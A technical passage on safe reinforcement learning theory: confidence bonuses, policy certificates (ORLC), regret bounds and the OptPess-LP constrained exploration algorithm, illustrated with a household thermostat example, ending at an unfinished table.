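Let V\*_h(s) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn from state s between step h and the end. This number depends on the house, not on what the program has observed. Suppose the program has tried an action n times and arrived in states s′₁, …, s′_n. Then V\*(s′₁), …, V\*(s′_n) are n draws from one distribution, with values between 0 and H. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to their average, and the error is at most H times an ordinary radius, with no factor of S. The program does not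 know V\*, but the bound uses only its range. A bonus of about (1 + H) times the radius is enough to keep the upper bound above V\*.

A lower bound has to hold for the policy that the program is about to run, and the program computed that policy from the same observations it uses for the bound. The policy's value at later steps therefore depends on those observations, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a function chosen independently of them, does not apply.

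The resulting error can be large. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the program has tried it 100 times. It will have reached about 63 of the states. Suppose its policy earns 1 from those states, where it had data to learn from, and 0 from the others. The later reward then averages exactly 1 over the program's observations, but its true average is about 0.63. For a function fixed in advance with values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.37 would be more than seven standard deviations.

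#### Bounding the whole distribution

One remedy is to make the bound hold for every function of the next state, and so for every policy. The bonus (1 + HS)β does this by bounding the error in each next-state probability separately.

Bounding the error over sets of states gives a narrower interval. Among functions between 0 and 1, the error is largest for one that equals 1 on some set of states and 0 elsewhere, as in the example. A union bound over all 2^S such sets puts ln 2^S, or about 0.69 S, inside the square root of the radius, so the width grows with √S instead of S. *Unifying PAC and Regret* and Dann and colleagues both include an event of this kind. Dann and colleagues write φ for the radius for a single average, and bound the sum of the absolute errors in a set of transition probabilities by 2√S φ.

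*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a guarantee for all policies in a different way. Its proof applies probability bounds only to terms that do not contain the policy, so taking the worst case over policies afterwards does not add to the failure probability δ. A factor of √S appears in this proof too.

The factor of √S is probably not an artefact of these proofs. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that no method can estimate every distribution over S outcomes from n draws with a total error much below √(S/n). It also proves that evaluating all policies at once to within ε requires at least order H²S / (d_m ε²) episodes, where d_m measures how often the data reach the least-visited state and action. Widths shrink as one over the square root of the number of episodes,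 so a factor of S in episodes is a factor of √S in width.

#### Anchoring to the optimal value

Dann and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by not requiring the guarantee to hold for every policy. They need a lower bound only for the policy their algorithm runs, which gets closer to the optimal policy as data accumulate.

Write V^π for the value of that policy, and split the effect of the transition errors into two parts:

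Σ (P̂ − P) V^π = Σ (P̂ − P) V\* − Σ (P̂ − P)(V\* − V^π).

The first part involves only the fixed function V\*, so it needs no factor of S. The second part corrects for the difference between the optimal policy and the current one. The program cannot observe V\* − V^π, but this difference lies between 0 and U − L, because V\* is at most U and V^π is at least L. The program has already computed U and L for the next step, so it can also compute a bound on the correction.

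The correction multiplies two errors, the error in the probabilities and the gap U − L. Both shrink with more data, so their product shrinks faster than either. The bonus is then of order

Hφ + SH²φ²,

compared with H√S φ for the whole distribution. The number of states now appears only next to φ², which falls in proportion to 1/n.

The small problem shows when this helps. At the first of its three steps, after 10,000 visits and with five equally likely next states, the bonus that covers the whole distribution is 0.28 in the formulas of Dann and colleagues. The anchored bonus depends on the gap between the bounds at the next step.

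| Gap at the next step | Anchored bonus |
|---|---|
| 2 (the largest possible) | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.08 |

The anchored bonus is larger than the other when the program has no information about the next step, but about a third the size of the other once the gap is small. The program does not have to choose between them in advance, because both are valid on the good event. The more refined version of the algorithm computes several such widths and uses the smallest.

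It is less clear how to use anchoring for a safety limit on a separate cost. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues picks its policy from all those whose pessimistic cost is below the ceiling, so the pessimistic cost has to be right for every one of them, including those far from optimal. Even a policy that earns almost as much as the best safe policy may have a quite different cost. Their bonus includes a factor of S so that the guarantee covers the whole set.

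### Policy certificates

Dann and colleagues use the two bounds to tell people in advance how well the next policy will do. Before each episode k, their algorithms output the policy π_k and two *certificates*: an interval I_k for the policy's expected reward, and a number ε_k, at least the length of I_k, that bounds how far the policy falls short of the optimum. Someone who finds the certificates unsatisfactory can intervene before the episode starts.

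An algorithm has an *individual policy certificates* (IPOC) bound F if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets two conditions. The certificates must be correct in every episode:

V(π_k) ∈ I_k and V\* − V(π_k) ≤ ε_k for all k.

They must also become informative, in one of two senses. In the cumulative version, the sum ε₁ + … + ε_K is at most F for every number of episodes K. In the mistake version, for every threshold ε, at most F episodes have a certificate above ε, where F depends on ε. Without this condition, an algorithm could output the interval from 0 to H in every episode and never be wrong.

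A cumulative IPOC bound is also a regret bound, since each episode's loss is at most ε_k. The reverse does not hold, because a regret bound limits the total loss over many episodes without identifying the bad ones. Another common guarantee, *probably approximately correct* (PAC), can limit how many episodes are worse than the optimum by more than ε, but it doesn't identify them either. With certificates, the owner of the house can stop the learning on any day and keep the policy with the smallest ε_k so far.

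Like the safety limit, a certificate concerns an expected total, not the result of a single day. It does not restrict what the program tries, so Dann and colleagues describe their work as orthogonal to safe exploration, since it shows users the effect of exploration and leaves the decision to them. However, a certificate can easily be used as a safety check. If the limit is a floor on expected reward, the program can run the new policy when the lower end of I_k is above the floor, and run the baseline otherwise.

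#### ORLC, step by step

The algorithm for problems with a table of states is ORLC, short for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates". Given δ, it does the following in each episode.

1. It updates the visit count n, the average reward r̂ and the transition frequencies P̂ for every state and action. Since the transition probabilities do not depend on the step here, ORLC pools the visits from all H steps.
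2. It sets U and L to zero after the last step and works backwards. At each step, it computes a width for every state and action:

   ψ = (1 + √12 σ) φ(n) + 45 S H² φ(n)² + (1/H) Σ P̂ (U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}),

   where σ is the standard deviation of U_{h+1} when P̂ generates the next state.
3. It computes the optimistic value r̂ + Σ P̂ U_{h+1} + ψ and the pessimistic value r̂ + Σ P̂ L_{h+1} − ψ, and cuts both off at 0 and at the number of steps left.
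4. In each state it selects the action with the highest optimistic value. U_h(s) and L_h(s) are the optimistic and pessimistic values of that action.
5. When it reaches the first step, it outputs the policy with the interval from L₁ to U₁ at the starting state, and sets ε_k to the interval's length.
6. It runs the policy for one episode and records what happened.

In step 4, another action may have a higher pessimistic value than the selected one. ORLC does not use that value, because L must be a lower bound on the value of the policy that will run. The certificate ε_k is valid because U₁ is at least the optimal value and L₁ is at most the policy's value, so the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value cannot exceed U₁ − L₁.

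The three terms of ψ match the parts of the argument so far. The first covers the error in the reward and in the average of V\*. It uses a Bernstein-type bound, so it is small when the next state makes little difference. The third grows with the uncertainty about later steps. The second contains the terms of order φ² and has a large constant. In the small problem, this second term is 1.55 after 10,000 visits, which is more than the reward of a whole step. Dann and colleagues chose this form to simplify the presentation, and their refined version has the same guarantees.

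#### How the lower bound improves the upper bound

The upper bound includes ψ, which depends on the gap U − L, so computing a lower bound changes how ORLC explores, even if the user never looks at the certificates.

A Bernstein-type width for the optimal value depends on how much V\* varies between the possible next states, but V\* is unknown. The program can compute the variance of U instead, but then it has to allow for the difference U − V\*, which is also unknown. UCBVI-BF (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) limits this difference through a long argument about regret, which adds a term of order √(H³K) to its regret bound. ORLC replaces U − V\* with U − L, which is at least as large and has already been computed. This removes the extra term, which improves the leading term of the bound when an episode has more steps than there are state-action pairs.

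In simulations on random problems with 20 states and 4 actions, ORLC reached the optimal policy much faster than UCBVI-BF with 10-step episodes, and its lead was larger with 50-step episodes. It also beat UBEV, the algorithm from *Unifying PAC and Regret*. Dann and colleagues think the lead over UCBVI-BF is probably due to tighter bonuses. These runs used the refined version of ORLC, so they do not separate the effects of the lower bound and the better constants.

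#### Do certificates warn of a bad episode?

A certificate is most useful if it widens just before a policy does badly. Dann and colleagues tested whether this happens in a simulation whose conditions changed halfway through. They used ORLC-SI, a variant of ORLC for problems with *linear side information*. In these problems, the program receives a list of numbers, called the context, before each episode, and rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on it. For a house, the context might be the weather forecast.

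The simulated problem had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode. The context consisted of 10 numbers and affected only the rewards. For the first 2 million of the run's 4 million episodes, four of the ten numbers were almost always close to zero. After that, all ten behaved alike, so situations that had been rare became common.

The true gap between the program's policy and the optimal one jumped at the change, and so did the certificates. The program does not have access to the true gap, but the correlation between that gap and the certificate ε_k was 0.94 over the run.

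Certificates can correlate perfectly with the true gap and still be loose, as they would if every certificate were ten times the gap. A second test had a single state and a single step, again with 40 actions and a context of 10 numbers, and ran for 8 million episodes. The correlation was 0.88, but when the certificate was above 0.2, the policy was more than 0.2 below the optimum in just over 42 per cent of cases. A user who intervened at that threshold would have done so unnecessarily more than half the time. That may be acceptable if the intervention is a discount to a customer, the example in the paper, but it would be expensive if each intervention meant calling in a doctor.

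ORLC-SI also lacks the main refinement of ORLC. Its width multiplies the error in the transition probabilities by the sum of U over all next states. The paper left open whether the lower bound can tighten the upper bound in this setting too. The version in the simulations also used the fact that transition probabilities sum to one, which improved the estimates in practice.

The certificates can predict drops in reward even when nothing about the situation is new. In a bandit problem with 100 arms and no context, ORLC occasionally tried a poor arm that it could not yet rule out, and the certificates predicted the resulting drops in reward. Measuring how unfamiliar the context is would be a simpler way to get a warning in the first simulation, but it would miss these drops.

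## How fast does the gap between the upper and lower bounds close?

ORLC's certificates are correct from the first episode, but initially they only place the expected reward between 0 and H, so they are not useful until they narrow. How fast they narrow also limits regret, because the loss in each episode is at most the width of its certificate.

### From one step to a whole episode

The upper and lower values of an action contain the same estimated reward, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. This gives the recursion from the previous section:

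U_h − L_h ≤ 2b + Σ P̂ (U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}).

(This is an inequality because cutting the bounds off at 0 and at the number of steps left can only bring them closer together.) The gap at step h + 1 obeys the same inequality, and so on until the end of the episode, where the gap is zero. Substituting each inequality into the one before it leaves only bonuses:

U₁ − L₁ ≤ 2 E′[ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_H ].

Here b_h is the bonus for the state and action at step h, and E′ averages over episodes simulated in the estimated model.

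A bonus shrinks only when the program visits the state in the real house, and the model may send the policy to different states. Dann and colleagues therefore replace P̂ by the true P at every step, which introduces an error of Σ (P̂ − P)(U_{h+1} − L_{h+1}). On the good event, each estimated probability is wrong by at most about 2√P φ, where φ is the radius for a single average, and for any C > 0

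2√P φ ≤ P/C + Cφ².

With C proportional to H, the error is at most a fraction of order 1/H of the expected gap at the next step, plus a term of order SH²φ², which shrinks quickly. ORLC's bonus contains similar fractions of the next gap. Together they multiply the gap by at most (1 + 3/H)² per step, and by at most e⁶ ≈ 403 over an episode, regardless of its length. This factor appears only in the proof. ORLC computes its certificates directly from the data, and they can be much narrower than the proof guarantees.

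So the width of a certificate is at most a constant times

Σ w_h(s, a) b_h(s, a),

summed over all steps, states and actions. The weight w_h(s, a) is the policy's *occupancy measure*, the probability that it visits state s and takes action a at step h in the real house.

### Counting visits

Suppose for now that the bonus after n visits is 1/√n. Constants and logarithms only multiply the result. Since

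1/√n ≤ 2(√n − √(n−1)),

the contributions of N visits to one combination of state, action and step form a telescoping sum:

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N.

For 10,000 visits, the sum is 198.5 and the bound is 200. (The program computes its bonuses before the episode, so the current visit is not yet in the count. Correcting for this adds at most 1 per combination.)

There are SAH combinations, and K episodes produce HK visits. The sum of 2√N over all combinations is largest when the program spreads its visits evenly, because the square root flattens out as N grows. Each combination then receives K/(SA) visits, and the total is

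SAH × 2√(K/(SA)) = 2H√(SAK).

In the small problem with 5 states, 5 actions, 3 steps and 10,000 episodes, spreading visits evenly gives each of the 75 combinations of state, action and step 400 visits. The total is then 3,000, or 0.3 per episode. The average per episode falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The total is smaller if the program settles into a routine, and would be 600 if it always passed through the same three combinations.

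The constants still matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues' safety check uses a bonus of 16√(Z/n) in this problem, with Z ≈ 20.9. Summing twice this bonus in the same way gives an average of about 44 per episode, although the gap cannot exceed 3. This average drops below 3 only after about 2.7 million episodes.

### Expected and actual visits

The counting argument sums the bonuses over actual visits, while the bound on the certificate weights each bonus by the probability of a visit. These two sums are close. The program fixes its policy and bonuses before each episode starts, so the expected contribution of a combination is the probability of visiting it times its bonus. The differences between actual and expected contributions therefore form a martingale difference sequence.

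Such differences largely cancel over a long run. How much they can add up to depends on their variances, and the variance of a contribution of 1/√n is at most of order 1/n. The sum of 1/n over N visits grows only like ln N. Liu and colleagues use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum weighted by probabilities is at most

2H√(SAK) + 2HSA ln K + 6HSA + 5 ln(2HK/δ).

After 10,000 episodes of the small problem, the bound is 3,000 + 1,382 + 450 + 77 = 4,909, using the failure probability of 0.0125 allotted to this statement in the proof. The last three terms add about 64 per cent to the leading term. After a million episodes, the leading term is 30,000 and the other three add less than 9 per cent.

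### Why the variance saves a factor of √H

The value of the next state can be as large as H. A bonus based on this range is about H/√n, and the sum of the bonuses is of order H²√(SAK).

A Bernstein-type bonus uses σ/√n instead, where σ is the standard deviation of the value of the next state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over all visits satisfies

Σ σ/√n ≤ √(Σ 1/n) × √(Σ σ²).

The sum of 1/n is at most about SAH ln K. Since σ can be as large as H/2 at any step, a crude bound on the sum of σ² over an episode is H × H²/4, which would give no improvement.

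But σ cannot be that large at every step. If someone forecasts the day's total reward and revises the forecast every hour, the revisions are uncorrelated, so by the *law of total variance* their variances add up to the variance of the total. The total lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. For a 24-hour day, the values of σ² therefore add up to at most 144, whereas the crude bound is 3,456. An hour can have the largest possible σ of 12 only if a single random event in that hour determines the whole day's total, in which case σ is zero in every other hour.

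Over K episodes the sum of σ² is therefore of order H²K instead of H³K, and the sum of the bonuses is of order

√(SAH × H²K) = √(H³SAK)

up to logarithms, a factor of √H less than before. The forecasting argument concerns the value of the policy that is running. Zamir and colleagues need a similar limit for the variance of the optimal value V\* while the learner runs other policies, and prove that this sum averages at most 4H² per episode.

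Papers that assume transition probabilities are the same at every step, such as the one by Dann and colleagues, report a smaller power of H. Under this assumption, the learner can pool data from all steps, so it has to learn about SA state-action pairs instead of SAH combinations of state, action and step.

| Bonus | Fixed transitions | Step-dependent transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the next value, H/√n | √(H³SAK) | √(H⁴SAK) |
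| Standard deviation, σ/√n | √(H²SAK) | √(H³SAK) |

The expression √(H³SAK) can thus describe a crude bonus in an easier problem or a refined bonus in a harder one. Including the hour in the state converts a result for fixed transitions to one for transitions that vary by hour. This turns S states into SH and multiplies the rate by √H, or 4.9 for a 24-hour day. The notation can also mislead, because some papers write T for the total number of steps, HK, while Dann and colleagues use T for the number of episodes.

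The gap for Liu and colleagues' pessimistic costs closes more slowly. Its sum is of order H²√(S³AK) because their bonus contains a factor of HS. The actual errors in the transition probabilities contribute less by a factor of √S, so most of the gap comes from the bonus.

### How many certificates can stay wide?

Wide certificates can keep appearing forever even if the sum of the widths after K days is at most √K. For example, a program could issue a certificate of width 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and of width 0 on all other days. Dann and colleagues show that ORLC-SI, their algorithm for problems with side information, has no limit on the number of wide certificates.

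ORLC does have one. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ε > 0, the number of episodes with a certificate wider than ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² term comes from the variance argument. After k episodes the width is roughly √(SAH²/k), which is below ε once k exceeds SAH²/ε². The 1/ε term covers the parts of the bonus that shrink as φ², together with episodes in which the policy is fairly likely to reach a combination that the program has hardly seen. The proof ignores combinations that the policy almost never reaches, because they can add only a fraction of ε to the width.

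Halving ε quadruples the 1/ε² term and doubles the 1/ε term. For the small problem, without constants and logarithms, the bound grows as follows.

| ε | SAH²/ε² | S²AH³/ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,625 | 16,875 | 22,500 |
| 0.1 | 22,500 | 33,750 | 56,250 |
| 0.05 | 90,000 | 67,500 | 157,500 |
| 0.025 | 360,000 | 135,000 | 495,000 |

The first halving of ε multiplies the sum by 2.5 and the last by 3.1. The two terms are equal at ε = 1/(SH), which is 0.067 here. As ε falls further below that value, the factor for each halving approaches four. In that range, no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

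For the thermostat, with 20 states and 24 hours, 1/(SH) is about 0.002, which is far more precise than any household needs. Even if the transition probabilities were the same at every hour, the 1/ε term would be 16.6 million days at ε = 1, compared with 34,560 for the 1/ε² term. Halving ε would then only double the bound, but the bound is already too large to be useful. Dann and colleagues believe that a more involved analysis could reduce the corresponding term in their regret bound.

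Certificates can widen again after years of being narrow if the program switches to a policy that leads to a rarely visited state.

### Where the gap never closes

Each of these sums weights the bonus for an action in a given state by the probability that the current policy reaches that state and takes that action. If the program never turns the heater to full at noon in a warm room, its interval for that action stays as wide as on the first day, but the weight is zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the estimated transition probabilities may never converge to the true ones. The gap still closes because the program evaluates each policy in the model and then runs the same policy in the real house, collecting data on the states that the policy reaches.

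This is enough for regret. A policy with a narrow certificate is close to optimal even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere, because an unexplored action that might still be better would have a high upper value, and the program would choose it.

A policy that the program has never run is harder to certify. The width of its interval depends on how often it leads to unfamiliar actions. Suppose a candidate copies the current policy except in a cold room at 6 p.m., when it turns the heater to full, which the program has never tried. Six hours of the day remain, so the discomfort from then on could be anywhere from 0 to 6. If the room is cold at that time on one day in ten, this adds at most 0.6 to the pessimistic estimate. With a current estimate of 3.2 and a ceiling of 4, the candidate passes. If the room is cold at that time on half of all days, the addition could be as much as 3, and the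 candidate may fail. Running the current policy for another ten years would not change this, because it would produce no data on the untried action.

### The best possible rate without constraints

For step-dependent transitions, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(H³SAK). This is a *minimax* rate, meaning the best possible guarantee for the worst possible MDP. Zamir and colleagues take this lower bound from a 2021 paper by Domingues and colleagues. Earlier algorithms matched it except for logarithmic factors, which ranged from about √(log K) to (log K)³.

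At least part of this excess comes from the fixed logarithm Z in the bonus. Its square root, about 4.6 in the small problem, multiplies every bonus and so the whole sum.

In October 2026, Zamir and colleagues removed the logarithms from the leading term with an algorithm called MORE-UCBVI. The main part of its bonus is proportional to

√( (σ²/n) × log(B/(nσ²)) ), with B = HK/(SA),

where the logarithm falls as visits accumulate but never goes below 1. (Without the variance inside the logarithm, the bound would be larger by a factor of H. The paper credits ChatGPT with helping to refine this step.)

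Because the algorithm is no longer strictly optimistic, the proof adds the cost of bonuses that are too large to the cost of upper values that are too low. Up to constants, the two are

HSA√B + H²K/√B and H²K/√B.

A larger B makes the program explore more than it needs to, and a smaller B makes it miss good actions. With B = HK/(SA), every term equals √(H³SAK).

Upper values that are too low have only a small effect, by an argument similar to the gap recursion. If the upper value at the next step is too low, the error carries back to the current step, growing by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(4H). Unrolling this gives a sum of errors weighted by how often the *optimal* policy visits each combination in the real house. These weights do not depend on the data, so the proof needs only the average error at each combination to be small, and the upper bounds do not all have to hold at once.

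The full bound on expected regret is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)².

If we ignore constants, the leading term in the small problem overtakes the other only after about 4 billion episodes. The bonus also has a second part, equal to 4096H²S log(10HS²AK⁴)/n. With 10,000 episodes, this part never falls below 830, although an episode's reward cannot exceed 3. Zamir and colleagues expect that the constants could be much smaller. The result establishes how regret grows in very long runs, but a thermostat could not use the algorithm in its current form. Their paper leaves fixed transitions and a smaller second term to future work.

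### Could a safety check relax its bounds in the same way?

Zamir and colleagues do not consider safety constraints, but their concentration inequality allows a rough answer. Take the average of independent draws with variance σ² that never differ from their mean by more than c. The chance that the true mean ever exceeds the relaxed upper bound by Δ or more, at any number of draws, is at most

16δ(σ²/Δ² + c/Δ).

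Here Δ is the margin that a safety check would have to add to every cost.

Relaxing the bounds gains little when the permitted failure probability is small. Suppose a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are 10,000 visits, and the permitted failure probability for this one cost is 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all 10,000 visit counts gives a radius of 0.028. With the best choice of Δ, about 0.003, the relaxed bound plus the margin is 0.036. This is because making errors larger than Δ very unlikely requires a δ so small that it restores most of the logarithmic factor that relaxing the bounds removes. Better constants might reverse the comparison, but a fixed margin would still permanently exclude policies close to the ceiling, so longer runs would need a smaller margin.

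The regret proof also depends on the optimal policy being fixed, whereas a safety check must be accurate for whichever policy the program selects. The program selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, which favours policies whose costs it has underestimated. A small average error at each combination does little to prevent unsafe choices if the program tends to choose combinations where the error is large.

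Relaxed bounds would suit a weaker rule better, such as a limit on the total excess cost over all episodes. Small underestimates would then add up as regret does, though the program would still tend to select the policies they affect. The household would also have to accept policies that exceed the ceiling on some days.

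## How does an algorithm explore while keeping a cost under a limit?

OptPess-LP (Optimistic Pessimism-based Linear Programming), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps all of its bounds strict. Its inputs are the number of episodes K, the failure probability δ, the ceiling τ, a baseline policy π⁰ and the baseline's expected cost c⁰. The safety margin is ξ = τ − c⁰. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

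1. It updates its averages and computes the radius β for every state, action and step.
2. It computes an optimistic reward, r̂ + α_r β, and a pessimistic cost, ĉ + (1 + HS)β.
3. It adds up the baseline's pessimistic cost over an episode in the estimated model. If the total is (τ + c⁰)/2 or more, it runs the baseline.
4. Otherwise it takes all policies whose total pessimistic cost is at most τ, and picks the one with the highest total optimistic reward.
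5. It runs the chosen policy for one episode and records what happened.

The multiplier α_r in step 2 is much larger than the 1 + HS normally needed for optimism about reward, because it also has to compensate for a side effect of the safety check.

### Why no policy breaks the limit

By the value-difference lemma, every policy's total pessimistic cost is at least its true expected cost on the good event. The program only ever runs the baseline, whose cost c⁰ is below τ, or a policy that passed step 4, for which

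V_c(π) ≤ pessimistic cost of π ≤ τ.

The good event covers all K episodes, so this completes the proof of zero violation.

The proof does not use the reward, so a badly chosen reward bonus can cost the household money but cannot make the house too cold. The proof also works if c⁰ is only an upper bound on the baseline's cost, as long as that bound is below τ.

### Searching all policies with a linear program

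In step 4, the program has to search infinitely many policies. Without a cost limit, it could work backwards through the day and pick the best action in each state. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) explain in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that this method may fail with a constraint. The limit applies to the whole day, so whether the program can allow a cold room at 6 a.m. depends on how much discomfort is expected at other times and in other states.

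The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose a day has one step and expected discomfort is limited to 0.5. Switching the heater off saves 1 and causes 0.6 of discomfort, while the low setting saves 0.2 and causes 0.2. The low setting is the only fixed choice within the limit. A policy that switches the heater off with probability 0.75 and otherwise uses the low setting has an expected discomfort of 0.5 and saves 0.8 on average, four times as much as always using the low setting.

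The program therefore searches over occupancy measures q_h(s, a), the visit probabilities from the previous section, instead of actions. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these numbers, so the search is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem with fast standard solvers:

maximise Σ q_h(s, a) × optimistic reward,

subject to Σ q_h(s, a) × pessimistic cost ≤ τ,

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′, a′} P̂_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′) for every state s and step h > 1,

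and q_h(s, a) ≥ 0.

The third line makes the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of arriving there from the step before. At the first step, the probabilities must match the known distribution of starting states. Once the solver has found q, the policy takes action a in state s with probability

π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b).

The linear program has SAH unknowns, or 1,440 for the thermostat. Efroni and colleagues also describe an extended version, which searches over policies and all transition probabilities inside the confidence intervals. This version has S²AH unknowns, or 28,800 for the thermostat. *DOPE* (2021), a later safe algorithm with a better regret bound, uses a program of this kind.

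The smaller program searches over occupancy measures, and Efroni and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to cut off impossible values, such as a cost above the number of steps left, in that kind of search. They leave open whether an efficient method exists. Without a cutoff, pessimistic costs can be impossibly high early on. In the small problem with 10,000 episodes, the bonus for one step is 73 on the first day, although the whole day cannot cost more than 3.

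### The opening phase

With bonuses of that size, no policy passes the check, not even the baseline. Kitamura and colleagues call this a main technical challenge of the optimistic-pessimistic approach. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem in bandits by using the known exact cost of one safe action. They add uncertainty only to the part of a policy that differs from that action, so always playing the safe action passes the check from the first round. Kitamura and colleagues explain that this method is hard to extend to MDPs, where the limit applies to whole policies and a policy may be a complicated function of the estimates.

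Liu and colleagues instead run the baseline until they have enough data to certify that it is safe. Each run shrinks the bonuses in the states that the baseline reaches, so its pessimistic cost falls towards c⁰. With a ceiling of 4 and a baseline cost of 3, this phase lasts until the pessimistic cost is below 3.5. If the phase ended as soon as the pessimistic cost reached 4, there would be no room to try anything riskier, as with the heating schedule whose lower bound was exactly at the floor.

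The length of the phase follows from a short calculation. In each of these episodes, the baseline's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by at least ξ/2. Over N such episodes the excess adds up to at least Nξ/2. But the bonuses shrink with every visit, so up to logarithms the total excess is at most of order

H²√(S³AN) + H⁴S³A.

Both can be true only if N is at most of order

H⁴S³A / min(ξ, ξ²).

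For margins below 1, halving the margin makes this bound four times as large. The program repeats the test in step 3 every day, so it may return to the baseline if new data raise the pessimistic cost. The bound also counts these later days on the baseline.

Even in a favourable case the phase is long. Take the small problem with a million episodes, a ceiling of 2 and a baseline cost of 1, and suppose that the baseline always passes through the same three combinations of state, action and step. Its pessimistic cost after n episodes is then about

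1 + 3 × 16 × √(25.5/n),

which falls below 1.5 after about 235,000 episodes. If the baseline cost were 1.5, the phase would take about 940,000 episodes, nearly the whole run. Most of this is due to the factor 1 + HS = 16 in the bonus. With a bonus 16 times smaller, 235,000 episodes would become about 900.

If the owner knows that the baseline is safe but doesn't know its cost, the program can estimate the cost first. It runs the baseline until the distance between the average cost and the ceiling is at least three times the confidence radius, and then uses the upper end of the interval as c⁰. For example, with a ceiling of 4, an average of 3.4 and a radius of 0.2, it would use 3.6. The true cost is at least 3.2, so the true margin is at most 0.8, and the program works with a margin of 0.4. The factor of three ensures that it always keeps at least half of the true margin. (Liu and colleagues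 use a radius of order 1/√(kH) after k episodes. This is too small for a total that can range from 0 to H, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives order H/√k. A wider radius lengthens the estimation but leaves the argument intact.)

### The best safe policy can fail the check

Efroni and colleagues name two conditions that make optimism work in a constrained MDP. The program must consider the best safe policy π\* in every episode, and it must never estimate a policy's value as worse than its true value. The estimated reward of the chosen policy is then always at least what π\* earns, and any shortfall in actual reward comes from uncertainty that the next episode reduces. Their algorithms meet the first condition by estimating the constrained cost optimistically, so they never rule out π\*. This also admits some unsafe policies, and the total excess cost can grow as √K.

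OptPess-LP rules out the unsafe policies but may also rule out π\*. When the limit τ restricts how much reward a policy can earn, π\* typically has a cost of exactly τ, so its pessimistic cost stays above τ while any uncertainty remains.

An ordinary reward bonus can then leave the program stuck. Suppose the ceiling is 1.0 and the program has these estimates.

| Policy | Pessimistic cost | Optimistic reward | True reward |
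|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar alternative | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best safe policy | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The best safe policy has a true cost of 1.0, but it fails the check. The program could still use it half the time, because a half-and-half mixture with the baseline passes:

½ × 1.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 1.0.

However, the mixture's optimistic reward is only 0.5, so the program chooses the alternative at 0.6. Running the alternative may produce no data about the states and actions that only the best policy uses. If so, the estimates stay the same and the program loses 0.3 every day for the rest of the run.

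### Making the mixture attractive

Liu and colleagues solve this by enlarging the reward bonus. If the best policy's optimistic reward were 1.8 instead of 1.0, the mixture would be worth 0.9, as much as the best policy really earns. Enlarging the bonus barely changes the alternative's optimistic reward, because the alternative is familiar and its bonus is close to zero. The program would then choose the mixture, or something that looks at least as good.

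The bonus can shrink as the program learns. Once the best policy's pessimistic cost falls to 1.1, its permitted share rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. An optimistic reward of 1.2 is then enough, since 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

To find the size of bonus that always works, let x be the sum of the radii β that π\* meets over an episode in the estimated model. Three facts hold on the good event once the opening phase is over:

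- The pessimistic cost of π\* is at most τ + 2(1 + HS)x.
- The baseline's pessimistic cost is below τ − ξ/2.
- The optimistic reward of π\* is at least V_r(π\*) + (α_r − 1 − HS)x.

From the two costs, the permitted share of π\* in the mixture is at least

γ = ξ / (ξ + 4(1 + HS)x).

Even if the baseline earns nothing, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least γ times that of π\*. This has to be at least V_r(π\*), which is no more than H. Solving for the multiplier gives

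α_r = (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/ξ).

The uncertainty x cancels because it determines both how much reward the mixture loses and how large the bonus is, so the same multiplier works in every episode.

This bonus is larger than an ordinary one by a factor of order H/ξ. In the small problem with a margin of 0.5, the factor is 25. After 10,000 visits, the ordinary bonus is 0.73 and the enlarged one is 18, even though the reward lies between 0 and 1.

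The idea comes from Pacchiano and colleagues, who use a wider confidence interval for reward than for cost. In their multi-armed bandit, the interval's multiplier is 1 for cost and 1 + 2/ξ for reward. There is no factor of H because the reward in a single round is at most 1. They tested the algorithm on four arms, including a safe arm with zero cost, and regret grew as they lowered the cost limit towards zero. With only one state, the linear program solved each round always has a solution that gives positive probability to at most two arms.

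#### Turning a coin toss into a policy

The mixture in the proof uses one coin toss at the start of an episode to choose between two policies, then follows the chosen policy until the episode ends. OptPess-LP searches only policies that depend on the current state and step, and not on an earlier coin toss. One of these policies still has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, because the average of the two original policies' occupancy measures satisfies all the constraints on how probability moves from one step to the next.

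Suppose the best policy is in a cold room at 6 p.m. on 40 per cent of days and always turns the heater to full then, while the baseline is in that room at 6 p.m. on 10 per cent of days and always leaves the heater off. The half-and-half mixture is in the room on 25 per cent of days and turns the heater to full on 20 per cent of days. The policy without memory therefore chooses full in that room with probability 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. In the estimated model, it has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture.

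The program never constructs this policy, because π\* is unknown. The proof requires only that the policy exist and pass the check, since the linear program then returns a policy that looks at least as good.

### The regret bound

Liu and colleagues split the regret into three parts. Up to logarithms, they bound them as follows.

| Part of the regret | Bound |
|---|---|
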